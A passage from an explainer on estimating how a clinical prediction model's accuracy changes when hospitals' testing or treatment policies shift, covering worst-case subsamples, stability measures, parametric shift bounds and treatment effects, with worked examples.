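The first term averages to the actual loss on the selected records. The second averages to zero if the selection takes exactly a share 1 − α of each kind of patient. So the fitted model mainly determines which records belong in the subsample, and the actual losses determine how bad that subsample is.

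The correction can't repair errors in how μ̂ ranks the records. If the ranking is wrong, the algorithm measures the loss on a subsample that isn't the worst one, so the estimate is too low and the model looks safer than it is.

### A dispute about the correction

Li and colleagues deny that this estimator removes the bias. Subbaswamy and colleagues fit the threshold as a function of Z on the folds other than the held-out one, and Li and colleagues argue that errors in this fitted threshold also need a correction. They say the proof that small errors in μ̂ and η̂ have no first-order effect is incorrect, partly because it cites a theorem about optimised quantities where nothing is being optimised. Their own version uses a single threshold, recalculated on each held-out fold.

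The conclusion of the proof appears to be right, although the complaint about the citation is fair. In the simplified formula, η̂ is multiplied by 1 − ĥ / (1 − α), which averages zero for every kind of patient when the threshold is at the correct quantile. A small error in η̂ therefore has almost no direct effect. The error also moves a few records into or out of the subsample, but this changes very little because their expected loss is close to the threshold. The remaining bias is roughly proportional to the square of the error.

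Both groups consider the plain plug-in estimate inadequate, and later work on related problems supports them. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) develops tests for drops in a model's performance within particular subgroups. The paper recommends a similar correction, on the grounds that plug-in estimates can't readily give valid tests. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate performance at a new site when past decisions determined whose outcomes are known. In experiments on the eICU records, their corrected estimator tracked the true loss more accurately than standard plug-in methods.

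### The confidence interval

The averaging in step 5 makes the confidence interval simple. Let ψᵢ be record i's contribution to the average minus the final estimate R̂, and let σ̂² be the average of ψᵢ² over all N records. The 95% interval is

R̂ ± 1.96 × σ̂ / √N

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that this is valid in large samples if the errors in μ̂ and η̂ shrink faster than N^(−1/3) and some technical conditions hold. The error of an ordinary average shrinks as N^(−1/2), so the requirement leaves room for models whose errors shrink more slowly than that, such as neural networks. If the errors shrink too slowly, the interval may be wrong even if the estimate approaches the right value. If the fitted model can't represent the true μ, the estimate itself may approach the wrong value.

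Smaller shares make the interval wider. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that the variance scales with 1 / (1 − α)², so halving the share would quadruple it. With 1,000 patients in the laboratory example, the interval for accuracy is about ±2.7 percentage points at a share of 1, ±3.3 at 0.8 and ±5.1 at 0.5. The variance at 0.5 is nearly four times the variance at 1. If the loss has an upper limit, the variance usually grows more slowly at very small shares, because fewer records carry the large weights. At small shares, a fitted model may also smooth over a rare group with very high losses, which makes the estimated worst-case risk too low. The interval doesn't reflect this error.

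### A fix for yes/no decisions

The proof also assumes that expected losses vary smoothly among patients of each kind, which fails for a yes/no decision. Sick patients in the laboratory example have only two possible expected losses, 1 and 0.067, and for any share above 0.27 the threshold is exactly 0.067. The worst 80% should include 73% of the tested sick patients, but they are all tied at 0.067. A tiny error in η̂ would put all of them in the subsample or leave them all out.

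Subbaswamy and colleagues break the ties at random by adding a separate random number between 0 and ε to each μ̂ᵢ before fitting the threshold. They use the same noisy values to decide who is in the subsample, so the threshold can fall partway through the tied group. The noise never lowers the worst-case risk and can raise it by at most ε. They set ε to 0.00001, or a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy.

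### Reading the curve

The usual output is a curve of worst-case accuracy against the share kept. The curve starts at the ordinary test-set accuracy, at a share of 1, and can only fall or stay level as the share shrinks, because every policy allowed at a larger share is also allowed at a smaller one. In the laboratory example, accuracy falls slowly at first, by about 5 points between shares of 1 and 0.8, then by another 16 points by 0.5. It reaches 15% at a share of 0.27 and stays there at smaller shares, because the search has already found the worst possible policy.

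An analyst who has a share in mind reads off the accuracy, preferably at the lower edge of the confidence interval. One who has a minimum acceptable accuracy in mind can read the curve the other way. If the minimum is 65%, the curve crosses it at a share of 0.69. No policy can push accuracy below 65% unless it makes some decision more than 1.45 times as likely for some kind of patient. Li and colleagues call this crossing point a certificate of robustness. The smaller it is, the better. (They write α for the share itself, which is 1 − α here.)

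The curve can also be used to compare the model with a simple guess. In the laboratory example, guessing that everyone is sick is 50% accurate under any testing policy. The model's curve crosses 50% at a share of 0.47, so the model is guaranteed to beat this guess as long as no decision becomes more than 2.1 times as likely. Comparing two real models is harder because each has its own worst policy, so the model with the higher curve may still do worse at a particular hospital. Subbaswamy and colleagues compare their main model with a simpler clinical score under the same policies by running both on the subsamples that are worst for the main model.

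The algorithm returns the selected records along with the accuracy, so the analyst can see what the worst policy looks like. The obvious things to check are the testing rates for sick and healthy patients separately. In the laboratory example, the overall testing rate stays at 50%, so an analyst who checked only that rate might conclude that nothing had changed.

Li and colleagues tested whether curves of this kind help in choosing a model. They compared four neural networks that classify land use in satellite images. On images taken up to 2013, all four had an accuracy of about 60%. The lowest average loss was 2.44, while a network based on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, had a loss of 2.78. But the CLIP-based network did better on the worst-case subpopulations, and its advantage was larger for smaller subpopulations. On images from 2016 to 2018, its loss was 2.84,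 compared with 2.94 to 3.55 for the others. On images from Africa, where all four did worst, its loss was 3.08, compared with 4.46 to 5.61. The subpopulations differed in characteristics such as location, year and cloud cover, so this is evidence about changes in population more than changes in policy.

### How small a shift is enough to do harm

The certificate of robustness starts from an acceptable loss and asks how large a shift the model can withstand. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, build a different measure on the same idea. They argue that people find it easier to decide how much error they can tolerate than to judge how large a shift is plausible. Their stability measure is the size of the smallest shift that raises the expected loss to a chosen threshold y:

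I = minimum over Q of KL(Q ‖ P), subject to E_Q[loss] ≥ y

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log density ratio under the new distribution. It is zero when nothing changes. Unlike the worst-case subsample, it does not cap individual density ratios, so a rare decision can become much more common if the rest of the distribution changes little.

This problem also has a simple dual:

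I = maximum over λ of { λy − log E_P[exp(λ × loss)] }

The smallest harmful shift multiplies the weight of each case by exp(λ × loss) and then rescales the weights, so the cases with the highest losses gain the most weight. A computer only has to search for the value of λ.

This form allows everything to shift. To apply it to a policy, we can use μ as the loss and rescale the weights separately for each kind of patient, which holds the distribution of Z fixed. For a yes/no decision, the smallest harmful shift is then a log-odds shift, with δ for each kind of patient equal to λ times the difference in expected loss between the two decisions. In the laboratory example with a minimum accuracy of 65%, λ is about 0.66, and δ is −0.62 for the sick and +0.46 for the healthy. Under this shift, doctors would test 59% of sick patients and 37% of healthy ones, close to the 61% and 39% where the worst-case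 curve crosses 65%.

The model's stability at that threshold is 0.034. Few people could say whether this is large, so the size of a shift is still hard to judge. The number is more useful for ranking models, and the testing rates behind it are easier to discuss with doctors.

Namkoong and colleagues tried such a ranking on an American health survey. They trained three models on data up to 2015 to predict whether a low-income person had visited a doctor in the past two weeks. They allowed shifts only in a few core variables, such as employment and health status, and set the threshold at an error rate of 44%, about three times the ordinary rate.

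| Model | Test error in 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees (LightGBM) | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |

The boosted trees had the lowest test error but also the lowest stability. In the survey data for later years, up to 2018, their accuracy dropped substantially, while the accuracy of logistic regression and the random forest did not. The boosted trees had relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health professionals, which changed a lot over the period. The stability measure also rated logistic regression well above the random forest, but the two performed about equally well in the later years. Namkoong and colleagues suggest that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons.

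They also prove how quickly the estimate's error shrinks as the number of records, n, grows. For a modest threshold, the error shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times the data. Higher thresholds depend on rarer and more extreme losses, and beyond a certain point the error shrinks more slowly. For losses with a roughly exponential distribution, the slowdown begins when the threshold is about twice the average loss. At four times the average, the error shrinks at about n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times the data. No other estimator can do substantially better across distributions of this type.

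The slowdown applies to losses with no upper limit, such as waiting times or costs. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this result doesn't apply to it. Even so, when the threshold is close to the highest loss in the data, the estimate depends on the few records with losses that high.

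## Restricting the search to policies that could occur

The worst-case subsample limits how much more common a decision may become but not how strange the new policy may be, and Thams and colleagues object to this. In the laboratory example, an analyst who chose a share of 20%, thinking it cautious, would be forecasting performance at a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

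The worst policy becomes odd well before that point. As the share shrinks, the search lowers the testing rate for sick patients and raises it for healthy ones, and both rates reach 50% at a share of 54%. At smaller shares, the worst policy tests healthy patients more often than sick ones. The analyst can set only the share, so excluding such policies also excludes sensible ones of the same size.

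### Giving the shift a shape

Thams and colleagues search a parametric robustness set instead. A robustness set is the collection of distributions that the search covers, and "parametric" means that a few numbers identify each one. The analyst takes the present policy on the log-odds scale, adds a shift function s(Z; δ), and puts bounds on δ:

New log-odds of a decision = present log-odds + s(Z; δ)

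The function must equal zero when δ is zero, so that the set includes the present policy. The table shows four choices.

| Shift function | What it changes | Laboratory example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Everyone's odds of a test, by the same factor | δ = −1.05 cuts testing from 50% to 30% of patients |
| δ₀ for everyone, plus δ₁ for the sick | The amount of testing, and how well doctors pick out the sick | δ₀ = 0 and δ₁ = −1 give 50% of the sick and 27% of the healthy |
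| δ × present log-odds | How sharply doctors distinguish between patients | δ = −1 gives every patient a 50% chance |
| A separate δ for each kind of patient | Anything | Any pair of rates strictly between 0% and 100% |

The last choice is the most flexible, but it needs a number for every kind of patient. Five yes/no characteristics already make 32 kinds.

Several policies can change at once. If a new hospital orders fewer tests and prescribes more steroids, each decision gets its own shift function and the other factors of the distribution stay the same. The decisions don't have to be yes/no. If the number of blood tests per patient follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, a shift of δ multiplies the average number by e^δ.

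For a drug dose or another continuous quantity, δ can shift the average, but the same shift can be larger for some patients than for others relative to the usual variation. Thams and colleagues give an example of two groups with the same average but variances of 1 and 0.001. Raising both averages by 1 shifts the first group by one standard deviation and the second by about 32. They suggest making the shift proportional to each group's variance when shifting both groups equally would be unrealistic.

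### Approximating the loss with a quadratic

For any single δ, the analyst can estimate the loss by reweighting. Finding the worst δ is much harder. With 30 parameters, trying just ten values of each would take 10³⁰ estimates, and a search that climbs uphill from the present policy can get stuck on a minor peak. Thams and colleagues therefore replace the loss with a quadratic that has the same value, slope and curvature at the present policy:

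Expected loss under δ ≈ present loss + G × δ + ½ × H × δ²

They call G the shift gradient and H the shift Hessian. Both are covariances. (The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive when they tend to rise together.)

To see why, take patients of one kind, whom doctors test with probability p. If μ₁ is the model's expected loss on those with a test and μ₀ its expected loss on those without, the average loss is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀. Adding a small δ to the log-odds raises p by about p(1 − p)δ, so the average loss changes by

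p(1 − p) × (μ₁ − μ₀) × δ

The part in front of δ is exactly the covariance between the loss and the decision among these patients. Averaging over all kinds gives the gradient, and a similar calculation gives the Hessian:

G = E[cov(ℓ, W | Z)]

H = E[cov(ℓ, (W − p)² | Z)]

If tested patients have lower losses than untested patients of the same kind, G is negative and a little more testing improves performance. H describes how this effect changes with the testing rate.

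The analyst can estimate G and H without density ratios, using one model that predicts the loss from Z and another that predicts the decision from Z. To get G, the analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual value, multiplies the two remainders for each patient and averages the products. To get H, the analyst follows the same steps but squares the decision's remainder before multiplying.

In the laboratory example, p(1 − p) is 0.197 for both sick and healthy patients. A test lowers the loss on a sick patient from 1 to 0.067 and raises the loss on a healthy one from 0 to 0.692. The covariances are therefore −0.183 for the sick and +0.136 for the healthy, which average −0.024. The corresponding figures for H are 0.085 and 0.063, with an average of 0.074. For a uniform shift, this gives

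Error rate ≈ 0.252 − 0.024δ + 0.037δ²

At δ = −1.05, the formula gives an accuracy of 68%, and the exact figure is 69%. The gap grows to 6 percentage points at δ = −2 (55% against an exact 61%) and 21 points at δ = −3 (34% against 55%). Less testing can't reduce the true accuracy below 50%, because the model classifies every untested patient as healthy, and half of all patients are healthy. But the formula is quadratic and has no such limit, so beyond about δ = −4.2 it gives an error rate above 100%.

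Thams and colleagues prove that, for a shift in one variable, the quadratic's error is at most half of δ² times the largest change in the covariance behind H as the policy moves from the old version to the new one. When that covariance stays constant, the quadratic is exact for a shift of any size. They show that this happens in a linear model with squared-error loss when only the mean of an input changes.

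The approximation's main advantage is its lower variance, especially for continuous variables. Thams and colleagues derive the variance of both methods for a normally distributed variable when the loss is the variable itself. By their formulas, reweighting has 1.3 times the variance of the approximation for a shift of one standard deviation, 11 times for two and about 860 times for three.

### Finding the worst shift

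When δ contains several numbers, G becomes a list of slopes and H a table of curvatures. The analyst limits the overall size of the shift by requiring that its length, the square root of the sum of the squared components, is at most λ. Maximising a quadratic within such a limit is known as the trust-region problem, and computers can solve it quickly even if the quadratic has several peaks. When the worst shift is at the limit, it satisfies

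(κI − H) δ = G

for some number κ that is no smaller than H's largest eigenvalue. (I is the identity matrix.) In the usual case, the computer only has to search for the one value of κ that makes the length equal λ, however many components δ has.

Suppose sick and healthy patients in the laboratory example each have their own δ and the length may be at most 1.05. The slopes are −0.092 for the sick and 0.068 for the healthy, and the curvatures are 0.042 and 0.031. With κ = 0.148, the worst shift is −0.87 for the sick and +0.59 for the healthy. Doctors would then test 53% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, and both the quadratic and the exact calculation give an accuracy of 61%. The overall testing rate falls only from 50% to 47%, so nearly all the loss of accuracy comes from doctors choosing less well whom to test.

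### Three rounds with domain experts

Setting bounds on δ requires judgement, and Thams and colleagues propose doing it in stages. The analyst searches within initial bounds for the policy under which the model performs worst, then shows people who know the field that policy's testing rates and the model's accuracy under it. If they find the policy unrealistic, the analyst tightens the bounds and searches again. The table shows three rounds in the laboratory example, using the shift function with δ₀ for everyone and δ₁ for the sick.

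| Round | Bounds | Worst policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Test all healthy patients and no sick ones | 16% |
| 2 | δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Test nobody | 50% |
| 3 | δ₁ = 0, δ₀ between −1.05 and 1.05 | Test 49% of the sick and 11% of the healthy | 69% |

(The hand calculation in the previous section gave 15% for the first policy. The small difference probably comes from the fitted model.)

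At present, a sick patient's odds of being tested are 7.4 times a healthy patient's. The second round limits δ₁ to between −1 and 1, which keeps that ratio between 2.7 and 20. The third round fixes the ratio at 7.4 and lets overall testing fall by at most 20 percentage points.

Worst-case accuracy rose in every round, although the model and data stayed the same. An analyst who wants the model to pass could keep tightening the bounds until it does. One safeguard is to ask the experts about the testing rates before they see the accuracy, though this differs from Thams and colleagues' procedure.

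The experts could also be wrong about what is unrealistic. A hospital that does no laboratory work at all is hard to imagine, but many hospitals don't offer some particular test. A less obvious weakness is that the third round assumes doctors at the new hospital distinguish sick from healthy patients exactly as well as those at the old one. If testing fell to the same 30% but δ₁ were −1, as the second round allowed, doctors would test 40% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, and accuracy would be 62% instead of 69%.

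### Searching one way and evaluating another

Thams and colleagues tested their search on a classifier that predicts gender from images of faces. They say they don't endorse this task, which researchers often use to study bias. The images came from a generative model that takes attributes such as age, baldness and glasses as inputs, so the researchers could generate new images under any shift and measure the classifier's true accuracy. These attributes aren't policies in the sense used here, but the calculation is the same.

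They let the probabilities of eight attributes shift, which took 31 parameters, and limited the length of δ to 2. They then searched for the worst shift with the quadratic approximation and, separately, by reweighting with a standard optimiser, on 100 validation sets of 1,000 images each. The classifier's accuracy fell from 91.2% to an average of 87.4% under the shifts that the approximation found, and to 88.9% under those that reweighting found. The approximation found the more damaging shift in 96 of the 100 runs and took 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds for reweighting.

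In a typical run, the worst shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. The classifier evidently relied on hair and lipstick. None of 400 random shifts of the same length reduced its accuracy as much.

Thams and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger limits. The table gives average accuracies. The first three columns of results are for shifts found using the approximation, and the last two are for shifts found using reweighting.

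| Limit on length (λ) | True accuracy | Forecast by approximation | Forecast by reweighting | True accuracy, reweighting's shift | Forecast by reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

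For shifts chosen using the approximation, reweighting's average forecasts are within about 2 points of the truth. When reweighting is also used to choose the shift, its forecasts are far too low, by 47 points at the largest limit. Every reweighted estimate contains some noise, and a search over 31 parameters finds the shifts for which a few misclassified images happen to have very large weights. Thams and colleagues suspect this kind of overfitting. The approximation avoids this problem because it doesn't use weights, but its forecasts fail at large shifts for the same reason as in the laboratory example.

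An analyst should therefore search with the approximation and evaluate the result by reweighting. Evaluating on records that the search did not use should remove some of the remaining bias. When λ was 8 or 10, however, searching by reweighting found shifts that were actually more damaging than those the approximation found. At those values, it makes sense to run both searches and evaluate both shifts on fresh records. If the shifted variable is continuous, the weights may be too extreme for the final evaluation, so the analyst should still check the effective sample size.

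### The cost of bounds that are too wide or too narrow

The width of the bounds can change which of two models looks better. Thams and colleagues compare the age-only model described earlier, which no testing policy affects, with one that also uses the test order and result. The age-only model performs better if testing falls drastically, but the full model has the lower worst-case loss if δ stays between −1.5 and 1.5. Requiring robustness to every conceivable policy could therefore mean discarding useful test results to guard against a policy that no hospital has.

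Bounds that are too narrow are more dangerous, because you can't detect the mistake from the output. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case loss can be misleadingly optimistic if the chosen shifts leave out important real changes. This applies to the shape of the shift as well as its size. If the set allows only uniform shifts and the new hospital stops testing patients under 40, even very wide bounds on δ won't cover its policy.

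Research on training models shows a similar trade-off. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that training against too broad a set may make a model fit the data poorly, while training against too narrow a set may miss meaningful variation. In the experiments of *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), training against a worst case beat a rival robust method once the assumed shift was larger than the real one. That advantage shrank as the assumed shift grew further, because the added caution increasingly hurt performance.

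Narrow bounds are less of a problem for worst-case subsamples because they make no assumption about the form of the new policy. Thams and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, and it is sensible to compute the subsample curve first. If the model passes at a share small enough to cover known differences between sites, there is no need to debate shift functions. If it fails, the analyst can examine the worst policy, ask whether any site might adopt something like it, and build a parametric set that excludes only policies the experts have a reason to rule out.

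### Using several sites to set the bounds

Differences between existing sites are better evidence than intuition about which policies are plausible. Published rates are enough to roughly bound a uniform shift. On the log-odds scale, the lowest and highest rates of early steroid use in the Pennsylvania intensive-care units are 2.1 apart, and the test-ordering rates of the two hospitals that Subbaswamy and colleagues studied are 0.9 apart. A rate of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so one small hospital that happened to test all its patients would make the raw range useless.

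Overall rates say nothing about δ₁, which describes how well doctors pick out the sick. Bounding it requires patient records from each site:

1. At each site, fit the same model of the decision given Z.
2. Subtract the home site's coefficients from each other site's. The differences are that site's δ₀ and δ₁.
3. Allow for chance. Small sites produce extreme estimates, which a hierarchical model would pull towards the average.
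4. Draw bounds around the sites' values, with some margin for sites that are not in the data.

The table applies the second step to the laboratory example and three invented hospitals. The last column shows the accuracy of the home hospital's model at each of them.

| Hospital | Sick tested | Healthy tested | δ₀ | δ₁ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 73% | 27% | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 60% | 20% | −0.39 | −0.21 | 71% |
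| C | 80% | 50% | +1.00 | −0.61 | 70% |
| D | 50% | 10% | −1.20 | +0.20 | 70% |

The obvious bounds are the smallest and largest value in each column, −1.20 to 1.00 for δ₀ and −0.61 to 0.20 for δ₁. The worst policy within them combines the low testing of hospital D with the poor selection of hospital C. It tests 31% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and accuracy is 61%, well below that at any of the four hospitals. Such a hospital may not be possible, because in these data hospitals that test less also select better. The bounds form a rectangle, which ignores that pattern. An ellipse around the points would reflect it, and the trust-region problem would be just as easy to solve. The rectangle is still the safer choice here, because four hospitals are far too few to establish the pattern.

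Some policy differences between sites may reflect their patients. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) separates the differences in multi-site data into a systematic part, which reweighting can correct, and a random part, which the paper treats as additional variance. Likewise, only the policy differences that remain after adjustment for patient characteristics should widen the bounds.

Recent multi-site studies mostly use such differences to train robust models rather than to set bounds for a test, but they must also decide how large a shift to allow for. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) used records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases on three continents. Its method penalises a model whose average error differs between databases. In theory, for linear models, this protects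 against shifts that are larger than those between the training databases but in the same directions. How much larger depends on a number γ. The method helped most at the least similar sites. In predictions of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, it reduced the squared error of a tree-based model by about 1% for four of the databases and about 3% for a Chinese children's hospital.

Choosing γ proved difficult. Londschien and colleagues left out one database at a time and picked the γ that gave the best average predictions for the omitted databases. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for the six similar databases but too small for the three that differed most, including the children's hospital. Leaving out one site at a time is also a natural way to check policy bounds. The analyst sets the bounds from the other sites and sees whether the omitted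 site's policy falls inside them. But passing this check only shows that the bounds suit sites like those in the data.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, point out that researchers often make the bound proportional to the shifts seen between training sites. If a new site shifts in a direction that no training site did, the training data may be compatible with several worst cases, and Kostin and colleagues plan for the worst of these. On gene-expression data, existing methods fell further behind this approach as more of the test data came from unfamiliar conditions.

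For a testing policy, the equivalent is a group of hospitals that all identify sick patients equally well. Their records would put δ₁ at zero everywhere, and using that as the bound would repeat the assumption of the third round. The home hospital's records can still show how much damage a change in δ₁ would do, if they provide enough support, but the analyst would need another source to estimate how far δ₁ might move. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) addresses the same lack of data from the new site. It starts from basic domain knowledge about how likely each feature is to change, assumes the most uncertain distribution of changes that fits, and uses that distribution to calculate the size of the robustness set.

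Ordinary differences between sites also appear to be milder than a worst-case search assumes. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social-science experiments. For each pair of sites, they measured how much the participants' recorded characteristics differed and how much the results still differed after accounting for those characteristics. On a standardised scale, the second difference was usually no larger than the first. Prediction intervals based on the worst case contained the results from other sites often enough but were unnecessarily wide.

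Jin and colleagues attribute this to many small, accidental differences between laboratories trying to follow the same protocol. They caution that the pattern may not hold when a site changes its recruitment strategy, for example from university students to middle-aged people. Adopting a new testing rule is also a deliberate change. Ordinary variation between sites is therefore a reasonable guide to the policy of another hospital of the same type, but for an announced policy change, the bounds should be based on the new rule.

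## Forecasting performance when treatment changes the outcome

In the invented hospital, 100 patients have the disease whether or not doctors test them. A new testing policy changes the data the model receives, but not how many patients are sick. Treatment, however, can prevent the outcome the model predicts. If one hospital gives a preventive drug to most high-risk patients and another rarely does, similar patients will have fewer heart attacks at the first hospital. A model that forecasts correctly at one hospital will therefore be wrong at the other.

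Treatment also makes the forecast depend more on good records. In the testing examples, Z included disease status, so the weights compared sick patients with other sick patients. Z can't include the outcome of a treatment, so the records from before the treatment decision must include everything about the patient's prognosis that influenced the doctor.

### Treatment before, after and because of the forecast

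Some patients are already on treatment when the model makes its forecast, and the model may use this as a feature. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of PREDICT, a model built from the records of over 400,000 primary care patients in New Zealand. For a certain woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it forecasts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within 5 years. If we change only the medication entry to "no", the forecast falls to 8%. The medication probably isn't harming her. Patients who take it are more likely to have had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk but isn't included in the model.

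A treatment used this way, like a test order, is evidence of what a doctor thought. The drug would be weaker evidence of risk at a site that prescribes it to people with milder problems. A user of the model could easily misread the 8% as the woman's risk if she stops taking the drug.

Training only on treated or only on untreated patients has the same problem, because doctors chose who went into each group. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide whether new patients should start it.

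Some patients start treatment after the forecast but before the outcome. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, call this treatment drop-in. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, forecasts the 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers ignored statins that patients started during those ten years. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a person may therefore have a low forecast partly because similar people later took statins.

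The best-known case is a model from the 1990s that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Its developers hoped hospitals could safely send low-risk patients home. The model predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals had been treating them intensively and they usually recovered. Sending them home would have removed the care that made their risk low.

If a hospital had followed that advice, using the model would have changed its treatment policy. A forecast based on past practice can become invalid once doctors use it to change that practice, a problem that van Geloven and colleagues call the prediction paradox.

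### Two groups at two sites

A small example shows how drop-in affects a model used in a new setting. Patients in group H have a 40% risk of a heart attack without treatment and a 20% risk with it. Patients in group L have a 30% risk and never receive treatment. The groups are the same size, and the model's only input is the patient's group.

Site A treats 80% of group H, so the group's observed risk there is 0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 40% = 24%. A model trained at site A correctly forecasts 24% for H and 30% for L. Site B treats 30% of group H, so the group's risk there is 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 40% = 34%. The table shows how the model from site A performs at both sites and at a site that treats nobody.

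| | Site A | Site B | Nobody treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of H treated | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Risk in H | 24% | 34% | 40% |
| Risk in L | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Model's forecast for H | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Model's forecast for L | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| AUROC | 0.538 | 0.477 | 0.445 |
| Average squared error | 0.196 | 0.222 | 0.238 |

At site B, the forecast for group H is 10 percentage points too low, and the model ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Its AUROC is below 0.5, which is worse than ranking patients at random.

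The squared error rises by 0.026, but only 0.005 comes from the wrong forecast. The rest arises because a 34% risk is closer to 50% than a 24% risk is, which makes individual outcomes harder to predict. Even a model that forecast every risk at site B correctly would have an error of 0.217. When treatment changes the outcome, it therefore helps to compare the forecast loss with the lowest loss any model could achieve under the new policy, so that the analyst doesn't blame the model for an unavoidable increase.

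The reweighting method described earlier can recover the 34% from site A's records alone. Suppose these records contain 1,000 patients from group H, and that 160 of the 800 treated patients had heart attacks, as did 80 of the 200 untreated patients. Each treated patient gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375, and each untreated patient gets 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5. The weighted number of heart attacks is 160 × 0.375 + 80 × 3.5 = 340, or 34% of 1,000. Applying the same weights to the losses gives the model's squared error at site B. The effective sample size is only about 390, because the 200 untreated patients account for 70% of the total weight.

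### When doctors act on something unrecorded

The weights give the right answer only if treated and untreated patients in group H would have had the same risk under the same treatment. The table shows three situations that would produce identical records at site A. In each, the analyst sees 160 heart attacks among 800 treated patients and 80 among 200 untreated patients, and so forecasts 34% for site B.

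| What determines a patient's risk | Whom site A treats | Forecast for B | Actual risk at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment halves everyone's risk from 40% to 20% | 80%, chosen for reasons unrelated to risk | 34% | 34% |
| A frail fifth have a 40% risk and the rest 20%, and treatment does nothing | Everyone who isn't frail | 34% | 24% |
| For the 80% with a warning sign, treatment cuts the risk from 60% to 20%; the rest have a 40% risk without treatment | Everyone with the sign | 34% | 44% |

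In the second row, doctors withhold an ineffective treatment from frail patients. The risk is the same at sites A and B, and the model would transfer perfectly, although it was forecast to fail. In the third row, doctors treat the patients in most danger. If site B treats only 30% of the group, all of whom have the sign, another 50% have the sign but go untreated. The risk is then 0.30 × 20% + 0.50 × 60% + 0.20 × 40% = 44%, and the forecast is too optimistic.

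More patients from site A wouldn't help, but a randomized trial of the treatment in group H would. The risk in its untreated arm would be 40% in the first situation, 24% in the second and 56% in the third.

Without a trial or an assumption about how doctors choose, the records can only put limits on the risk, as they did for the untested patients earlier. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) states that, in general, the range is as wide as the share of people who did not receive the treatment option being assessed. In group H, 800 patients were treated, so the range is 80 percentage points wide, and the risk if nobody received treatment is between 8% and 88%. The paper also mentions that econometricians in the 1970s developed models that narrow such a range to a single number by assuming how treatment choices relate to outcomes, but it describes those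 assumptions as hard to believe too.

### Three kinds of performance to forecast

"How accurate is this model?" has several answers when treatment changes the outcome. An analyst should say which of these three is meant:

| Performance | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Under current care | How well the model forecasts what happens to patients treated as they are now | An ordinary test set, and a treatment policy that stays the same |
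| Under a stated new policy | How well it would forecast outcomes if, say, the site treated 30% of group H | Consistency, no hidden confounders, and support for every decision the new policy makes |
| Under no treatment | How well it forecasts the risk patients would face if nobody received treatment | The same conditions, with some untreated patients of every kind |

Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome is what the same treatment would produce under the new policy. Boyer and colleagues list several ways this can fail. One patient's treatment may affect another's outcome, as a vaccine does. People may behave differently because someone is studying them. One name in the record may also cover several treatments. For example, "statin" may include different doses, or prescriptions the patient never collected. They consider this last problem especially likely in routine health records.

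Boyer and colleagues show that a model can leave out some confounders as long as the test records include all of them. A hospital could therefore test a simple bedside score on a detailed research dataset, if the dataset records why doctors treated people.

To estimate untreated risk when some patients start treatment during follow-up, the method of Keogh and van Geloven keeps these patients in the data until they start treatment, then stops following them and gives more weight to similar patients who remain untreated. Dropping them entirely would make early heart attacks too common in the remaining data, because someone who has a heart attack in the first month has had little time to start a statin.

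A model's performance under current care is a poor guide to whom doctors should treat. If site A used its model to treat only patients with a forecast above 27%, it would stop treating group H, whose risk would then rise from 24% to 40%. It would also start treating group L, though its records contain no evidence of how that group would fare with treatment. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* reports that most available models in that field still estimate prognosis under the care patients have been receiving. It warns that a high forecast risk does not show that a particular therapy would help.

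### Forecasting for a different treatment rate

Most recent methods use the forecast both to test an existing model and to build a better one. Kim uses Kennedy's formula for multiplying the odds of treatment to fit a model that predicts outcomes under a shifted treatment policy. Moving from site A to site B multiplies the odds by (0.30 / 0.70) / (0.80 / 0.20) = 0.107, which makes Kim's weights for group H exactly 0.375 and 3.5.

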